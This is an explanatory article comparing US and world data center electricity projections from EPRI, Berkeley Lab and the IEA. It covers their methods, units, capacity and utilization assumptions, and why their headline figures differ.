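# Projections of data center electricity demand from EPRI, Berkeley Lab and the IEA

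## What the projections measure, and in what units

Data centers house large numbers of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Their electricity use in the United States barely changed in the early and middle 2010s, because more efficient machines offset the growth in computing. It began to rise around 2017, and artificial intelligence (AI) has since helped make data centers one of the fastest-growing loads on the US grid. Utilities and governments want to know how much more it will grow, because a developer can open a data center in two or three years, while power plants and transmission lines often take longer. They most often cite projections from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) and the International Energy Agency (IEA).

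### The forecasters

EPRI is a nonprofit research body that works with electric utilities and their new customers. Its DCFlex program, which tests ways for data centers to ease the strain on the grid, has more than 60 members, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). The earliest of the projections was EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), published in May 2024. EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (2024) followed in October. Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) published new scenarios in *Powering Intelligence 2026* in February 2026.

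The US Department of Energy funds Berkeley Lab's data center work. In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress called for an update of the lab's 2016 study, and the lab published that update in December 2024 as *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report: 2025 Update* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) revised the figures and extended them to 2030. It came out in June 2026, and the year in its subtitle refers to its data.

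The IEA is an intergovernmental agency in Paris with 32 member countries, but its secretariat publishes its own views, not necessarily the members'. It published its projection in *Energy and AI* in April 2025 and updated it in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

The projections from EPRI, Berkeley Lab and the IEA are not fully independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be. The IEA adopted Berkeley Lab's method, both organizations buy or borrow data from the market research firms IDC and Omdia, and the outside reviewers of the IEA's 2025 report included Arman Shehabi of Berkeley Lab and Tom Wilson of EPRI. All three use scenarios (the IEA calls them cases), which are projections based on stated assumptions, with no probability attached. EPRI warned readers in October 2024 not to take its scenarios as predictions.

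### Where the electricity goes

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that servers, which process data and run software, use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center. Storage systems use about 5%, and the networking equipment that moves data between machines uses up to 5%. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so data centers also need cooling, which uses from about 7% of the total at an efficient "hyperscale" site, the very large kind that cloud companies operate, to over 30% at a less efficient site that a single company runs for itself. Backup power systems and lighting use some of the rest.

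Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 145 megawatt-hours in total to run computers that use 100 has a PUE of 1.45, the US average for 2024 in Smith and colleagues' model. Sites that serve AI equipment have a much lower PUE, about 1.15, so the national average falls as AI takes a larger share of the load, even if no older building changes.

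PUE is useful for checking published estimates. In its 2024 paper, EPRI attributed 40% to 50% of a typical data center's electricity to computing equipment, which would mean a PUE of 2 to 2.5. But in the same paper it put the recent US average PUE at about 1.6, which would mean computing equipment uses over 60%. The lower share probably describes older or smaller sites.

A conventional server runs on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in any computer. An accelerated server also has accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Training an AI model and running it to answer users (inference) both take an enormous number of such calculations. An accelerated server uses less electricity per task for this work than a conventional one, but it draws far more power.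 The IEA notes that a server with eight accelerators can have a rated power (the most it can draw, according to its maker) above 10 kilowatts, while one with two is rated below 2 kilowatts. Average draw is well under the rating because servers spend part of the year idle or lightly loaded.

Smith and colleagues estimate that the US installed base, meaning all servers switched on in a given year, was 30.9 million in 2024, and that only 4.2 million of those servers had accelerators.

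### "AI demand" is an inference

No forecaster measures AI's electricity use directly. A meter records how much electricity a building uses, not which programs are running inside, and companies that rent out space or machines often know little about what their customers do with them. The totals for all data centers are also estimates, because few governments require operators to report consumption. The IEA describes every historical global figure as the output of a model.

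Forecasters therefore infer "AI demand" from an estimate, and they do not all use the same basis. In 2025 the IEA used accelerated servers as a proxy. These servers used 24% of server electricity worldwide in 2024, and 15% of all data center electricity. The agency calls the proxy imperfect, since some AI inference runs on conventional servers and some accelerated servers do scientific computing unrelated to AI. The 15% also evidently excludes the cooling and networking that serve these machines, because servers use about 60% of data center electricity, and 24% of 60% is a little over 14%.

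Smith and colleagues define "AI servers" differently, including some that have no accelerators, only CPUs with extra memory and faster networking. In its 2026 update, the IEA categorizes sites rather than machines, and estimates that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers. EPRI attributed 10% to 20% of US data center electricity to AI in 2024, and 15% to 25% in its 2026 FAQ. Because AI shares of 15% and 25% could describe the same machines, the total for all data centers is safer to compare.

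### Energy and power

The projections use two units that press coverage tends to confuse. The forecasters give annual electricity consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh), a unit of energy equal to one trillion watt-hours. The gigawatt (GW), a unit of power equal to one billion watts, measures how much a site draws, or could draw, at one moment. Since a year has 8,760 hours, a group of data centers that uses 100 TWh a year draws about 11.4 GW on average.

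Dividing a year's electricity use by the number of hours in the year gives only the average draw in gigawatts. Developers and utilities usually quote capacity instead, which has several meanings. Interconnection capacity is the maximum power a developer asks the grid to be able to supply to a data center. Smith and colleagues convert their projection of 649 TWh for 2030 into 148 GW of interconnection capacity. They calculate an average draw of 74 GW, then double it because they assume data centers use about half of the capacity they request. They add that the true ratio is not well documented.

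EPRI uses nominal capacity, which covers the computing equipment but not cooling. Actual load tends to be lower than nominal capacity. For example, EPRI reports that data centers in the territory of Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia's data center cluster, had a nominal capacity of around 5 GW in 2023 but a metered peak of about 3.1 GW.

A gigawatt figure alone doesn't show how much electricity data centers use in a year. Shehabi and colleagues at Berkeley Lab put the top of their range for 2028 at 132 GW, and EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) gives the same figure for the top of its range for 2030. The Berkeley Lab figure corresponds to 580 TWh a year and the EPRI figure to about 790 TWh, over a third more. A slide from EPRI (2026) labels its own 790 TWh scenario "94GW", which is close to the average draw.

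### Why the headline figures do not line up

Here are the main projections as printed.

| Projection | Published | Territory | Data center use | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | May 2024 | United States | 196–404 TWh in 2030 | 4.6–9.1% |
| Shehabi and colleagues (Berkeley Lab) | December 2024 | United States | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 6.7–12.0% |
| IEA | April 2025 | World | about 945 TWh in 2030 | just under 3% |
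| Blanford and colleagues (EPRI) | February 2026 | United States | 380–790 TWh in 2030 | 9–17% |
| IEA | 2026 | World | about 950 TWh in 2030 | around 3% |
| Smith and colleagues (Berkeley Lab) | June 2026 | United States | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |

The end years matter because growth is so fast. In the central case of Smith and colleagues, US use rises 40% in two years, from 464 TWh in 2028 to 649 TWh in 2030. The gap between the two American projections of 2024 is therefore wider than the difference between their published figures. Berkeley Lab's lowest figure for 2028, 325 TWh, was already above the second-highest of EPRI's four scenarios for 2030, 296 TWh. The IEA's cases run to 2035, and its analysts regard the years after 2030 as much less certain.

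The projections also cover different territories. The IEA's 945 TWh is for the world, while Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is for the United States alone. Comparing the two figures would put the US share of world consumption at about two thirds, but the IEA estimates that the share was nearly 45% in 2024, and its US projection for 2030 is only about 420 TWh.

The main difference in scope is cryptocurrency mining, which fills warehouses with specialized computers and can resemble a data center as a load on the grid. Both Berkeley Lab totals exclude it. EPRI excluded mining in a footnote to its May 2024 paper but included it in the October 2024 and February 2026 editions. EPRI put mining worldwide at around 110 TWh in 2022, and later reported that the US share of bitcoin mining had jumped to about 38% in 2021. Multiplying the two gives roughly 40 TWh, which would be a large addition to a national total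 of between 150 and 190 TWh. This estimate is crude because the first number covers all cryptocurrencies and the second only bitcoin, and the years differ.

The projections also start from different estimates of 2023 demand. EPRI gave a rounded 150 TWh (its scenarios imply about 152), while Shehabi and colleagues estimated 176 TWh. The gap reflects uncertainty about even recent demand rather than a difference in scope, since both figures exclude cryptocurrency mining. At 15% a year, the fastest growth rate EPRI considered, a difference of 24 TWh in 2023 would grow to about 64 TWh by 2030.

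Estimates of recent electricity use have since moved closer together. For 2024, Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh, the IEA about 180 TWh, and Blanford and colleagues at EPRI 177 to 192 TWh. The EPRI range now includes cryptocurrency mining, so the estimates agree slightly less closely than they appear to.

A percentage also depends on the total it is a share of, so each forecaster has to assume how much electricity everyone else will use in 2030. (EPRI's 2024 paper gives the same percentages as shares of "generation" in one place and "consumption" in another, even though generation is somewhat larger because power lines lose some electricity.) The 11.8% from Smith and colleagues rests on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. If NERC counts data centers the way Berkeley Lab does, its forecast implies that all other US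 demand will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. In 2024, EPRI assumed that other demand would grow by only 1% a year.

Berkeley Lab's projection of 649 TWh for data centers in 2030 is a different share of US electricity use if all other use grows at EPRI's slower rate of 1% a year. Neither organization published this calculation, but it uses their figures. Data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the US total, which leaves about 3,890 TWh for everything else. Six years of 1% growth would bring that to about 4,130 TWh. Adding the 649 TWh for data centers gives a total of about 4,780 TWh, of which data centers make up about 14%.

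The higher share may well be more accurate. Growth of 24% in six years is about 3.6% a year, and EPRI reports that total US load, data centers included, grew by only 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. To reach 24%, factories, electric cars and heat pumps would have to add demand faster than the country has seen recently.

Two projections can rank differently by share of US electricity than in terawatt-hours if they use different totals for US electricity. The top of EPRI's 2026 range is 17% of US electricity, while the top of Berkeley Lab's is 15.3%. But EPRI's figure is lower in terawatt-hours, at about 790 compared with Berkeley Lab's 843.

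## How EPRI projects demand from growth rates and planned construction

In both of its 2024 papers, EPRI estimated how much electricity data centers were already using and assumed a growth rate to 2030. In February 2026, it instead counted the data centers that developers were building or planning in each state and assumed how many would be running by 2030.

### The growth rates of 2024

In May 2024, EPRI projected demand by applying four growth rates to an estimate of 152 TWh for 2023. It took the rates from outside forecasts and from experts it had commissioned.

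| Scenario | Growth per year | Where the rate came from | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | A projection of the industry's financial growth by the data company Statista, made before the release of ChatGPT | 196 TWh | 4.6% |
| Moderate | 5% | A commissioned expert assessment | 214 TWh | 5.0% |
| High | 10% | An estimate by the consultancy McKinsey and another commissioned assessment | 296 TWh | 6.8% |
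| Higher | 15% | A commissioned assessment that fits rapid growth in AI and limited efficiency gains | 404 TWh | 9.1% |

The projections compound annual growth over the seven years from 2023 to 2030. At 3.7% a year, use rises from 152 TWh to 152 × 1.037⁷, or about 196 TWh, 1.3 times the 2023 figure. At 15% a year, it rises to 152 × 1.15⁷, or about 404 TWh, nearly 2.7 times the 2023 figure. The shares assume that all other demand grows 1% a year.

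This calculation doesn't use data on servers or buildings, so the result is no more reliable than the growth rate. The 3.7% rate is the least reliable because it measures financial growth rather than growth in electricity use. The two can differ for years, as they did in the 2010s.

The 15% rate also looked low almost immediately. At that rate, demand would grow from 152 TWh in 2023 to 175 TWh in 2024, well below the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimate for 2024. Part of the difference comes from EPRI's lower starting point.

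The May 2024 paper became well known for citing estimates that a ChatGPT request used 2.9 watt-hours of electricity, about ten times the 0.3 watt-hours of a traditional Google search. EPRI presented these figures as background on why AI might raise demand, but calculated its scenarios using only the 2023 total and the growth rates. A lower estimate for ChatGPT would therefore weaken the paper's account of AI without changing its projections. The paper also cited an outside estimate that putting a language model into every Google search would take 29.2 TWh a year. Even if all of that electricity were used in the United States, it would make up only about 12% of the growth in the 15% scenario.

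### The October 2024 revision

In October 2024, EPRI replaced the four rates with three: 6%, 12% and 18% a year. At these rates, data centers would use 5% to 11% of US electricity in 2030. EPRI based the new rates on its own view of how far recent growth might slow, rather than on a list of outside forecasts. In the 6% scenario, demand for AI levels off or efficiency improves sharply, while in the 18% scenario the rapid growth of recent years continues through the decade. EPRI said it had not built these scenarios from the underlying drivers of demand.

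EPRI did not use the applications that developers file with utilities, because many are speculative or were filed for the same project in several territories. It wrote that a projection based on them would probably be an upper bound.

### Counting projects in 2026

Sixteen months later, Wilson and colleagues did use planned projects. They collected data for each state on operating capacity, construction in progress and announced plans, then assumed that a different fraction of each group would be running by 2030. EPRI lists the fractions in its FAQ.

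| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

The Low and High scenarios correspond to about 380 and 790 TWh, though Smith and colleagues give the range as roughly 390 to 800 TWh. The Medium scenario comes to a little under 600 TWh if all other electricity use is the same in each scenario.

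EPRI says its new projections are about 60% higher than those of 2024, mainly because developers announced or started many projects in the preceding 18 months. The comparison must be with the October 2024 edition, since the new range is nearly double the one from May. Applying October's annual growth rates of 6% and 18% to May's starting figure of 152 TWh gives about 229 to 485 TWh, and the 2026 range is 63% to 66% higher. October's starting figure was probably a little higher than May's because it included cryptocurrency mining, which would bring the increase closer to 60%.

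Counting projects changes the projections for individual states even more. In May 2024 EPRI applied the same national growth rates to every state and projected that data centers would use 29% to 46% of Virginia's electricity in 2030. With actual projects included, EPRI's range is 39% to 57%, though its FAQ gives 41% to 59%. Virginia is the only state where the share is already above 20%, but eight states pass that level in the Medium scenario. A uniform growth rate would also largely miss the large sites planned in states that have few data centers today, such as Louisiana and Indiana.

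EPRI projects demand only to 2030 because later demand will depend mostly on projects that nobody has announced yet. New technology has limited time to change demand before then. In E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, Tom Wilson, the 2026 paper's lead author, argued that even a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to make much difference to demand through 2028.

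### From capacity to annual electricity use

A list of projects gives capacity in gigawatts, so EPRI has to assume how much of that capacity data centers will use on average. The calculation is:

annual use = nominal capacity × capacity factor × 8,760 hours

A data center's capacity factor is the average power draw of the whole site, including cooling, divided by the nominal capacity of its computing equipment. In October 2024, EPRI assumed capacity factors of 70% to 90% when it estimated recent electricity use.

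In its 2026 Low scenario, EPRI projects 380 TWh of electricity use a year and 56 GW of nominal capacity, which implies a capacity factor of about 77%. In the High scenario, it projects 790 TWh and 132 GW, which implies a factor of about 68%. A lower factor makes sense in the High scenario because more of its data centers would be new and still filling up with equipment.

However, both capacity factors are well above what EPRI's figures imply for 2024. EPRI estimates that data centers used 177 to 192 TWh that year and had 35 to 44 GW of capacity. Those ranges imply a capacity factor of about 53% at their midpoints and at most 63%. If data centers also ran at 53% in 2030, the same projects would use about 260 to 610 TWh instead of 380 to 790 TWh. The difference at the top of the range is about as much as all US data centers used in 2024.

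The factor may rise. Electricity use lags behind capacity when an industry is expanding quickly, and sites that opened in 2023 or 2024 should be much fuller by 2030. But in the High scenario, capacity at least triples in six years, so electricity use would still lag behind it.

Measurements also suggest caution about many planners' assumption that data centers will draw 90% or more of the power they request. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), written for the consultancy E3, examined metered data from one large utility's territory. Only two sites had a load factor (average draw divided by the site's own peak) above 90%, and fewer than half were above 80%. The paper also cites the California utility PG&E, which found that its data centers peak at about 67% of their nameplate capacity on average. A site with that peak and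 a load factor of 80% draws about 54% of nameplate on average, close to the 53% that EPRI's figures imply for 2024.

EPRI did its own check in Virginia by comparing load growth in Dominion's area with its estimate of data center consumption in the state. Both the peak and the minimum load had risen by roughly 3 GW, while EPRI estimated that data centers were using about 15 TWh a year more than in 2020. It inferred that the new data centers had a load factor of roughly 60%. Another possibility is that the 15 TWh estimate was too low. If data centers raised even the minimum load by 3 GW, they were drawing about that much around the clock, or 26 TWh over a year.

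### Duplicate projects and completion rates

The larger uncertainty in counting projects is how many are real. A developer who wants one data center has good reason to request power from several utilities, because the first to offer it may win the project and requests cost little to make. The developer usually signs a binding contract only after the utility gives a price and a date.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) collects testimony that this is common. The consultancy wrote it for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental advocacy group. A manager at PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, said that companies were pitching the same data centers in different places. A former Google engineering director put the number of connection requests at five to ten times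 the number of data centers that companies are actually building. These are people's impressions rather than counts, but utilities' own figures point the same way:

- American Electric Power (AEP), which serves parts of 11 states, had requests for 190 GW of new demand in its queue, but customers had made financial commitments for only 24 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global (2025).
- AEP's Ohio subsidiary saw requests fall from 30 GW to 13 GW after regulators approved a new tariff, as Bessasparis and colleagues report. Under the tariff, data centers must pay for 85% of the energy they request for 12 years, whether or not they use it.
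- Georgia Power's expected additions from large customers fell by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025, also according to Bessasparis and colleagues, as projects dropped out.

Some of the demand that disappeared in Ohio may have come from real projects that developers moved to another state. A national projection should still include those projects, but not duplicates.

EPRI accounts for double counting by discounting projects according to their stage, and it advises readers to treat announced capacity as an indicator of the pipeline rather than a forecast of near-term peak demand. Discounting by stage is sensible because duplication mostly affects projects in planning. A developer may propose the same building in three states but will build it in only one. The Low scenario is therefore the least exposed to double counting, and the High scenario, which includes all advanced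 projects and 30% of early ones, is the most exposed. The 76 GW difference between the two scenarios consists of projects still in planning, plus those under construction that the Low scenario leaves out.

The size of the discounts is a matter of judgment. EPRI describes them as alternative assumptions about project execution, and its FAQ cites no record of past completions to support 25%, 75% or 10%. Bessasparis and colleagues describe data on completion rates as limited. London Economics International says the same of the data behind the weights that utilities apply to early requests, because so few projects of this size have been completed or cancelled yet.

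AEP's firm commitments equal about 13% of its queue, slightly more than the 10% of early-stage projects included in EPRI's Medium scenario and much less than the 30% in the High scenario. The comparison is rough because a queue contains projects at every stage, and a customer who has signed a contract may still not build.

Some utilities avoid choosing a percentage. AEP Ohio counts only customers who have signed agreements, according to Bessasparis and colleagues. Georgia Power gives each project its own probabilities for location, timing and size, runs thousands of simulations and plans for the median result. The simulations show how uncertain the total is, but evidence for choosing the probabilities is as scarce as evidence for choosing a percentage.

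A count of planned projects can underestimate demand as well as overestimate it. Some developers aim to finish a data center in less than a year, so some of the sites running in 2030 may not have been on any list in February 2026. EPRI's published fractions include no allowance for them. London Economics International argues that the errors in such forecasts all lead to overestimation, but Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) concludes that utilities' forecasts to 2030 could be too high or too low.

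### Checking the forecasts against chip supply

Analysts can also test a pipeline of planned data centers against the number of chips the world can make. London Economics International added up the data center forecasts of grid operators and utilities that cover 77% of the US electricity sector, and found that they projected 57 GW of demand growth from 2025 to 2030. It estimated that each new AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, adds a little over 1,500 watts of demand in 2025 and over 1,750 watts by 2030. On those estimates, the projected growth would require an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.

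For supply, the consultancy started with the 3.85 million data center chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023, and assumed that output would grow by an average of 10.7% a year, to 7.9 million in 2030. That would be enough for 63 GW of new demand worldwide. Under the forecasts, US data centers would need about 90% of those chips, although the country accounts for slightly less than half of world demand. The consultancy therefore concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

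*Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026) gives the load in EPRI's scenarios as 45 GW (Low) and 94 GW (High) in 2030, up from 21–22 GW in 2024. The increase in the Low scenario would take up a little over a third of the 63 GW that London Economics International thought possible worldwide, and the increase in the High scenario would exceed it.

But London Economics International's estimate of chip supply was far too low. It implies the world received about 4.6 million AI chips in 2024. Smith and colleagues, using IDC's data, count just over 7 million for the United States alone. Their total includes custom chips such as Google's, some of which went to other countries, but GPUs alone account for 73% of it, or about 5.1 million. They expect 19 million chips in 2030, more than twice what London Economics International expected for the world.

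The mistake is probably in the growth rates, which London Economics International took from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. AI chips are a small part of that industry and have grown much faster. At 1,750 watts each, 19 million chips would add about 33 GW of demand in 2030 alone, though some would replace older chips. Chip supply therefore doesn't rule out EPRI's High scenario.

EPRI compares its 2026 range with Berkeley Lab's December 2024 projection and finds them roughly consistent through 2028. Berkeley Lab's projection starts from shipments of chips and equipment instead of construction projects.

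## How Berkeley Lab projects demand from server shipments

Berkeley Lab's researchers estimate how many servers are running in US data centers and how much power each draws on average, then add storage, networking and cooling. They argue that this avoids overestimates from counting projects whose developers have not yet chosen a power provider. The December 2024 and June 2026 projections use the same model with different inputs.

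### From shipments to servers in use

The calculation starts with the installed base, which changes each year as new servers arrive and old ones retire:

installed base = last year's installed base + shipments − retirements

Retirements in any year equal shipments L years earlier, where L is the average service life. In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues set L at 5 years for accelerated servers and 5.7 years for conventional ones. The accelerated servers running in 2030 are therefore the ones that manufacturers ship from 2026 to 2030. The shipment data end in 2025, so the shipment figures for all of those servers are forecasts.

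IDC supplies the shipment figures, but for AI it counts chips, which the researchers convert into servers. They use Omdia's estimates to divide GPUs among servers that hold two, four or eight, and assume that a server with custom AI chips holds five on average from 2026. On that basis, they estimate that manufacturers shipped over 1.5 million accelerated servers to the United States in 2024 and will ship 4.4 million in 2030. By then, nearly 19 million AI servers would be running, almost 40% of the installed base.

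### From rated power to annual electricity use

The model treats an AI server as either working, at a fixed fraction of its rated power, or idle, and averages the two according to its utilization:

operational power = operational fraction × rated power

average power = utilization × operational power + (1 − utilization) × idle power

The formula for conventional servers is the same, except that a measured maximum replaces operational power. The researchers then multiply by the number of servers and the hours in a year, add up all types of equipment, and apply PUE to include cooling and other overhead:

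total use = sum of (installed base × average power × 8,760 hours) × PUE

Some of the power inputs come from measurements. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory metered a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts (kW). It drew 1.8 kW when idle and 8.4 kW in a stress test at maximum load. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these measurements with public benchmark data from similar servers and found that even heavy training runs averaged no more than 76% of rated power. Shehabi and colleagues used an earlier version of this work to set the operational fraction at 70%, because some tasks don't use the hardware fully. They set idle power at 20% of rated power.

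Suppose the same H100 server does inference. It draws 7.14 kW when working (70% of 10.2) and 2.04 kW when idle (20% of 10.2). At 20% utilization, its average power is:

0.2 × 7.14 + 0.8 × 2.04 = 3.06 kW, or 30% of rated power

If utilization and idle power are both 30% instead, the server draws 3.06 kW when idle, and its average power is:

0.3 × 7.14 + 0.7 × 3.06 = 4.28 kW, or 42% of rated power

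Over a year, the server uses 37.5 megawatt-hours instead of 26.8, or 40% more, excluding cooling. Idle power has a larger effect than utilization. Raising idle power alone would bring the average to 38% of rated power, compared with 35% for raising utilization alone. At the lower settings, the server is idle four fifths of the time and uses more than half of its electricity while idle.

A training server at 80% utilization averages 60% of rated power, twice as much as the inference server at the lower settings.

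The 70% figure is less certain for inference, because Newkirk and colleagues measured only training. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes inference servers as shifting rapidly among prefill (processing the prompt), decode (generating the answer, at lower power) and idle. A single operational fraction must represent both prefill and decode. But the error may be modest at low utilization. If the right fraction were 50%, the server in the first example would average 26% of rated power instead of 30%.

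### The December 2024 projection

Shehabi and colleagues projected that US data centers would increase their electricity use from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, and gave no central estimate. For the upper bound, they combined the higher of two IDC forecasts of GPU shipments with the highest value they considered for every other uncertain input. For the lower bound, they used the lower forecast and the lowest values.

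| Input for 2028 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPU shipments | IDC's 2023 forecast | IDC's 2024 forecast |
| Operational fraction | 60% | 80% |
| Utilization, training | 75% | 85% |
| Utilization, inference | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| PUE | 10% below the central value | 10% above the central value |

Either extreme is unlikely, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. However, the range for inference utilization was very narrow, from 37.5% to 42.5%, and eighteen months later the lab cut its assumption to about 20%.

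### The June 2026 update

Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024, which is at the low end of the earlier range for that year. The estimate is low mainly because IDC lowered its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, and because the researchers now assume inference servers draw less power.

The update also has a central estimate, the reference case, of 649 TWh in 2030. Four sensitivity scenarios each change one part of it.

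| Scenario | Change from the reference case | Use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom AI chips | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips, known as ASICs | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Accelerated servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilization are each 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |

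A shorter lifetime lowers electricity use because the researchers keep shipments the same, so nobody replaces the servers that retire early. They reason that current orders already reflect how long buyers expect servers to last. If buyers have overestimated that lifetime and order replacements, electricity use would fall by less than 9%.

Combining the lowest values of every input, and then the highest, gives outer bounds of 521 and 843 TWh. The upper bound is further from the reference case (30% above) than the lower bound (20% below), partly because the lower bound keeps idle power and inference utilization at their reference values. The range therefore doesn't cover the possibility that inference servers draw less power than expected.

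### Why inference power matters most

In the reference case, AI servers use 55% of all data center electricity in 2030. Inference accounts for roughly 80% of AI server power that year, up from about 65% in 2024. The December 2024 report instead projected that training would overtake inference by 2028.

The worked example extends to the whole AI fleet. If 80% of the fleet does inference at 30% of rated power and 20% does training at 60%, the average is 36% of rated power. With the High Inference Energy settings, the average rises to 46%, a 28% increase. Smith and colleagues report the same increase in average power.

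The High Inference Energy scenario adds 133 TWh to annual electricity use without increasing the interconnection capacity needed. Smith and colleagues calculate 148 GW for 2030, the same as in the reference case, which means adding about 17 GW a year from 2024. The scenario has the same servers in the same buildings, but they draw more power over the year. Average draw rises from 74 GW to 89 GW, so data centers use about 60% of the 148 GW instead of 50%.

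Scenarios with fewer servers use less electricity and need less capacity. The Low Accelerator Lifetime scenario would need about 135 GW. Raising the 50% assumption to 60% would lower the capacity needed in the reference case from 148 GW to less than 125 GW.

### How good the inputs are

IDC's data are proprietary, so readers can't check them, and the forecasts have changed a great deal. Smith and colleagues report that recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are as much as 50% lower than earlier ones. Forecasts of revenue from those chips, however, rose substantially between mid-2025 and December 2025.

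The two changes are compatible if manufacturers sell fewer, larger and more expensive chips. IDC now forecasts high-end GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, based on how much silicon they contain. Power use rises with the amount of silicon, so half as many chips could draw about the same total power. But analysts derive the number of chips partly from revenue and an assumed average price, so a wrong price would make the electricity projection wrong too. The 15% reduction in Consolidated Deployment looks small compared with revisions of up to half.

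Projections from shipments are also limited by how far ahead chips are ordered, which is only six months to two years. Sarah Smith, presenting the work of Shehabi and colleagues in January 2025, said however that forecasts for three to four years could draw on chip orders and construction under way, but that longer ones were much more speculative. Both limits fall short of 2030 for data collected in late 2025.

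IDC has only a worldwide figure for custom AI chips such as Google's, and the reference case assumes that all of them are installed in the United States. This certainly overstates the US share, since Google rents out its chips in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere, but the error is probably limited. In the High ASIC scenario, 15% more custom chips add about 15 TWh, which implies that the custom chips in the reference case account for roughly 100 TWh. If a quarter of them were abroad, the reference case would fall by about 25 TWh, or 4%.

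Cutting inference utilization from 40% to about 20% has a larger effect. Several industry experts told Smith and colleagues that companies install enough inference servers for peak hours, so many servers are lightly used the rest of the time. That is plausible, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have no verifiable data on typical utilization. If the effect scales as it does in the High Inference Energy scenario, a return to 40% would raise the reference case to about 755 TWh. The upper bound of 843 TWh assumes only 30%, so the range doesn't cover the 40% utilization that the lab used in 2024.

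Experts also disagreed about how much power servers use when idle. Some thought it could reach 50% of rated power in AI data centers, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer supported 20%, but could not say whether customers change the settings after installation. If every AI server idled at 50%, the same scaling would give about 920 TWh in 2030, well above the upper bound. Measuring the idle power of a sample of commercial inference servers would reduce the projection's uncertainty more than revising the chip forecasts again.

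The published figures for PUE, which measures cooling and other overhead, are hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues give a 2030 average of 1.14 for sites that serve AI equipment and 1.36 for all data centers. If AI servers use 55% of the 649 TWh and have a PUE of 1.14, all other equipment would need a PUE of about 2. Shehabi and colleagues put the 2023 average below 1.4 for the large sites that house about three quarters of servers. If everything except AI servers had a PUE of 1.4, the reference case would be about 575 TWh. Either the total is too high or the 1.14 applies to only some of the AI servers.

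None of the scenarios includes a shortage of grid power, a supply chain failure or new regulation, except as far as IDC's analysts allowed for them. IDC's forecasts do account for chip and memory production. But the model has no delay between shipment and use, so it counts a server as running even if its data center is still waiting for a grid connection. EPRI's 2026 method has nearly the opposite weakness, since it counts buildings without checking whether there will be enough chips to fill them.

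Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of the December 2024 report, wrote in *New report out today* (2026) that analysts have a well-documented tendency to exaggerate the energy use of information technology, and advised regulators to examine the assumptions behind forecasts of explosive growth. Berkeley Lab itself has erred in both directions. In its 2016 study, the lab assumed that the power of the largest servers would grow 7% a year, reaching 20 kW by 2020, twice the figure it now uses. But it did not anticipate the rise of AI, and its later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than every scenario in the study.

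### Comparison with EPRI for 2028

EPRI's May 2024 scenarios end in 2030, but their growth rates also imply figures for 2028. Five years of growth from 152 TWh in 2023 gives 182 TWh at 3.7% a year and 306 TWh at 15%. The lowest figure for 2028 from Shehabi and colleagues is 325 TWh, so the two ranges don't overlap.

Part of the gap comes from Berkeley Lab's higher starting point. At 15% a year, its 176 TWh would grow to 354 TWh by 2028, which is within its range. The rest comes from faster growth, since the lab's range implies 13% to 27% a year. In October 2024, EPRI had already raised its top rate to 18%, which would take its 152 TWh to about 348 TWh in 2028.

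Shehabi and colleagues cited EPRI's May paper as an example of extrapolating from utilities' forecasts, which they noted have consistently been too high. Yet the update's reference case for 2028, 464 TWh, is about 50% above EPRI's highest path. It is also close to the middle of the lab's 2024 range, but this only weakly confirms that range because large changes offset one another. The researchers lowered inference utilization and GPU shipments, but added custom chips and more powerful GPUs.

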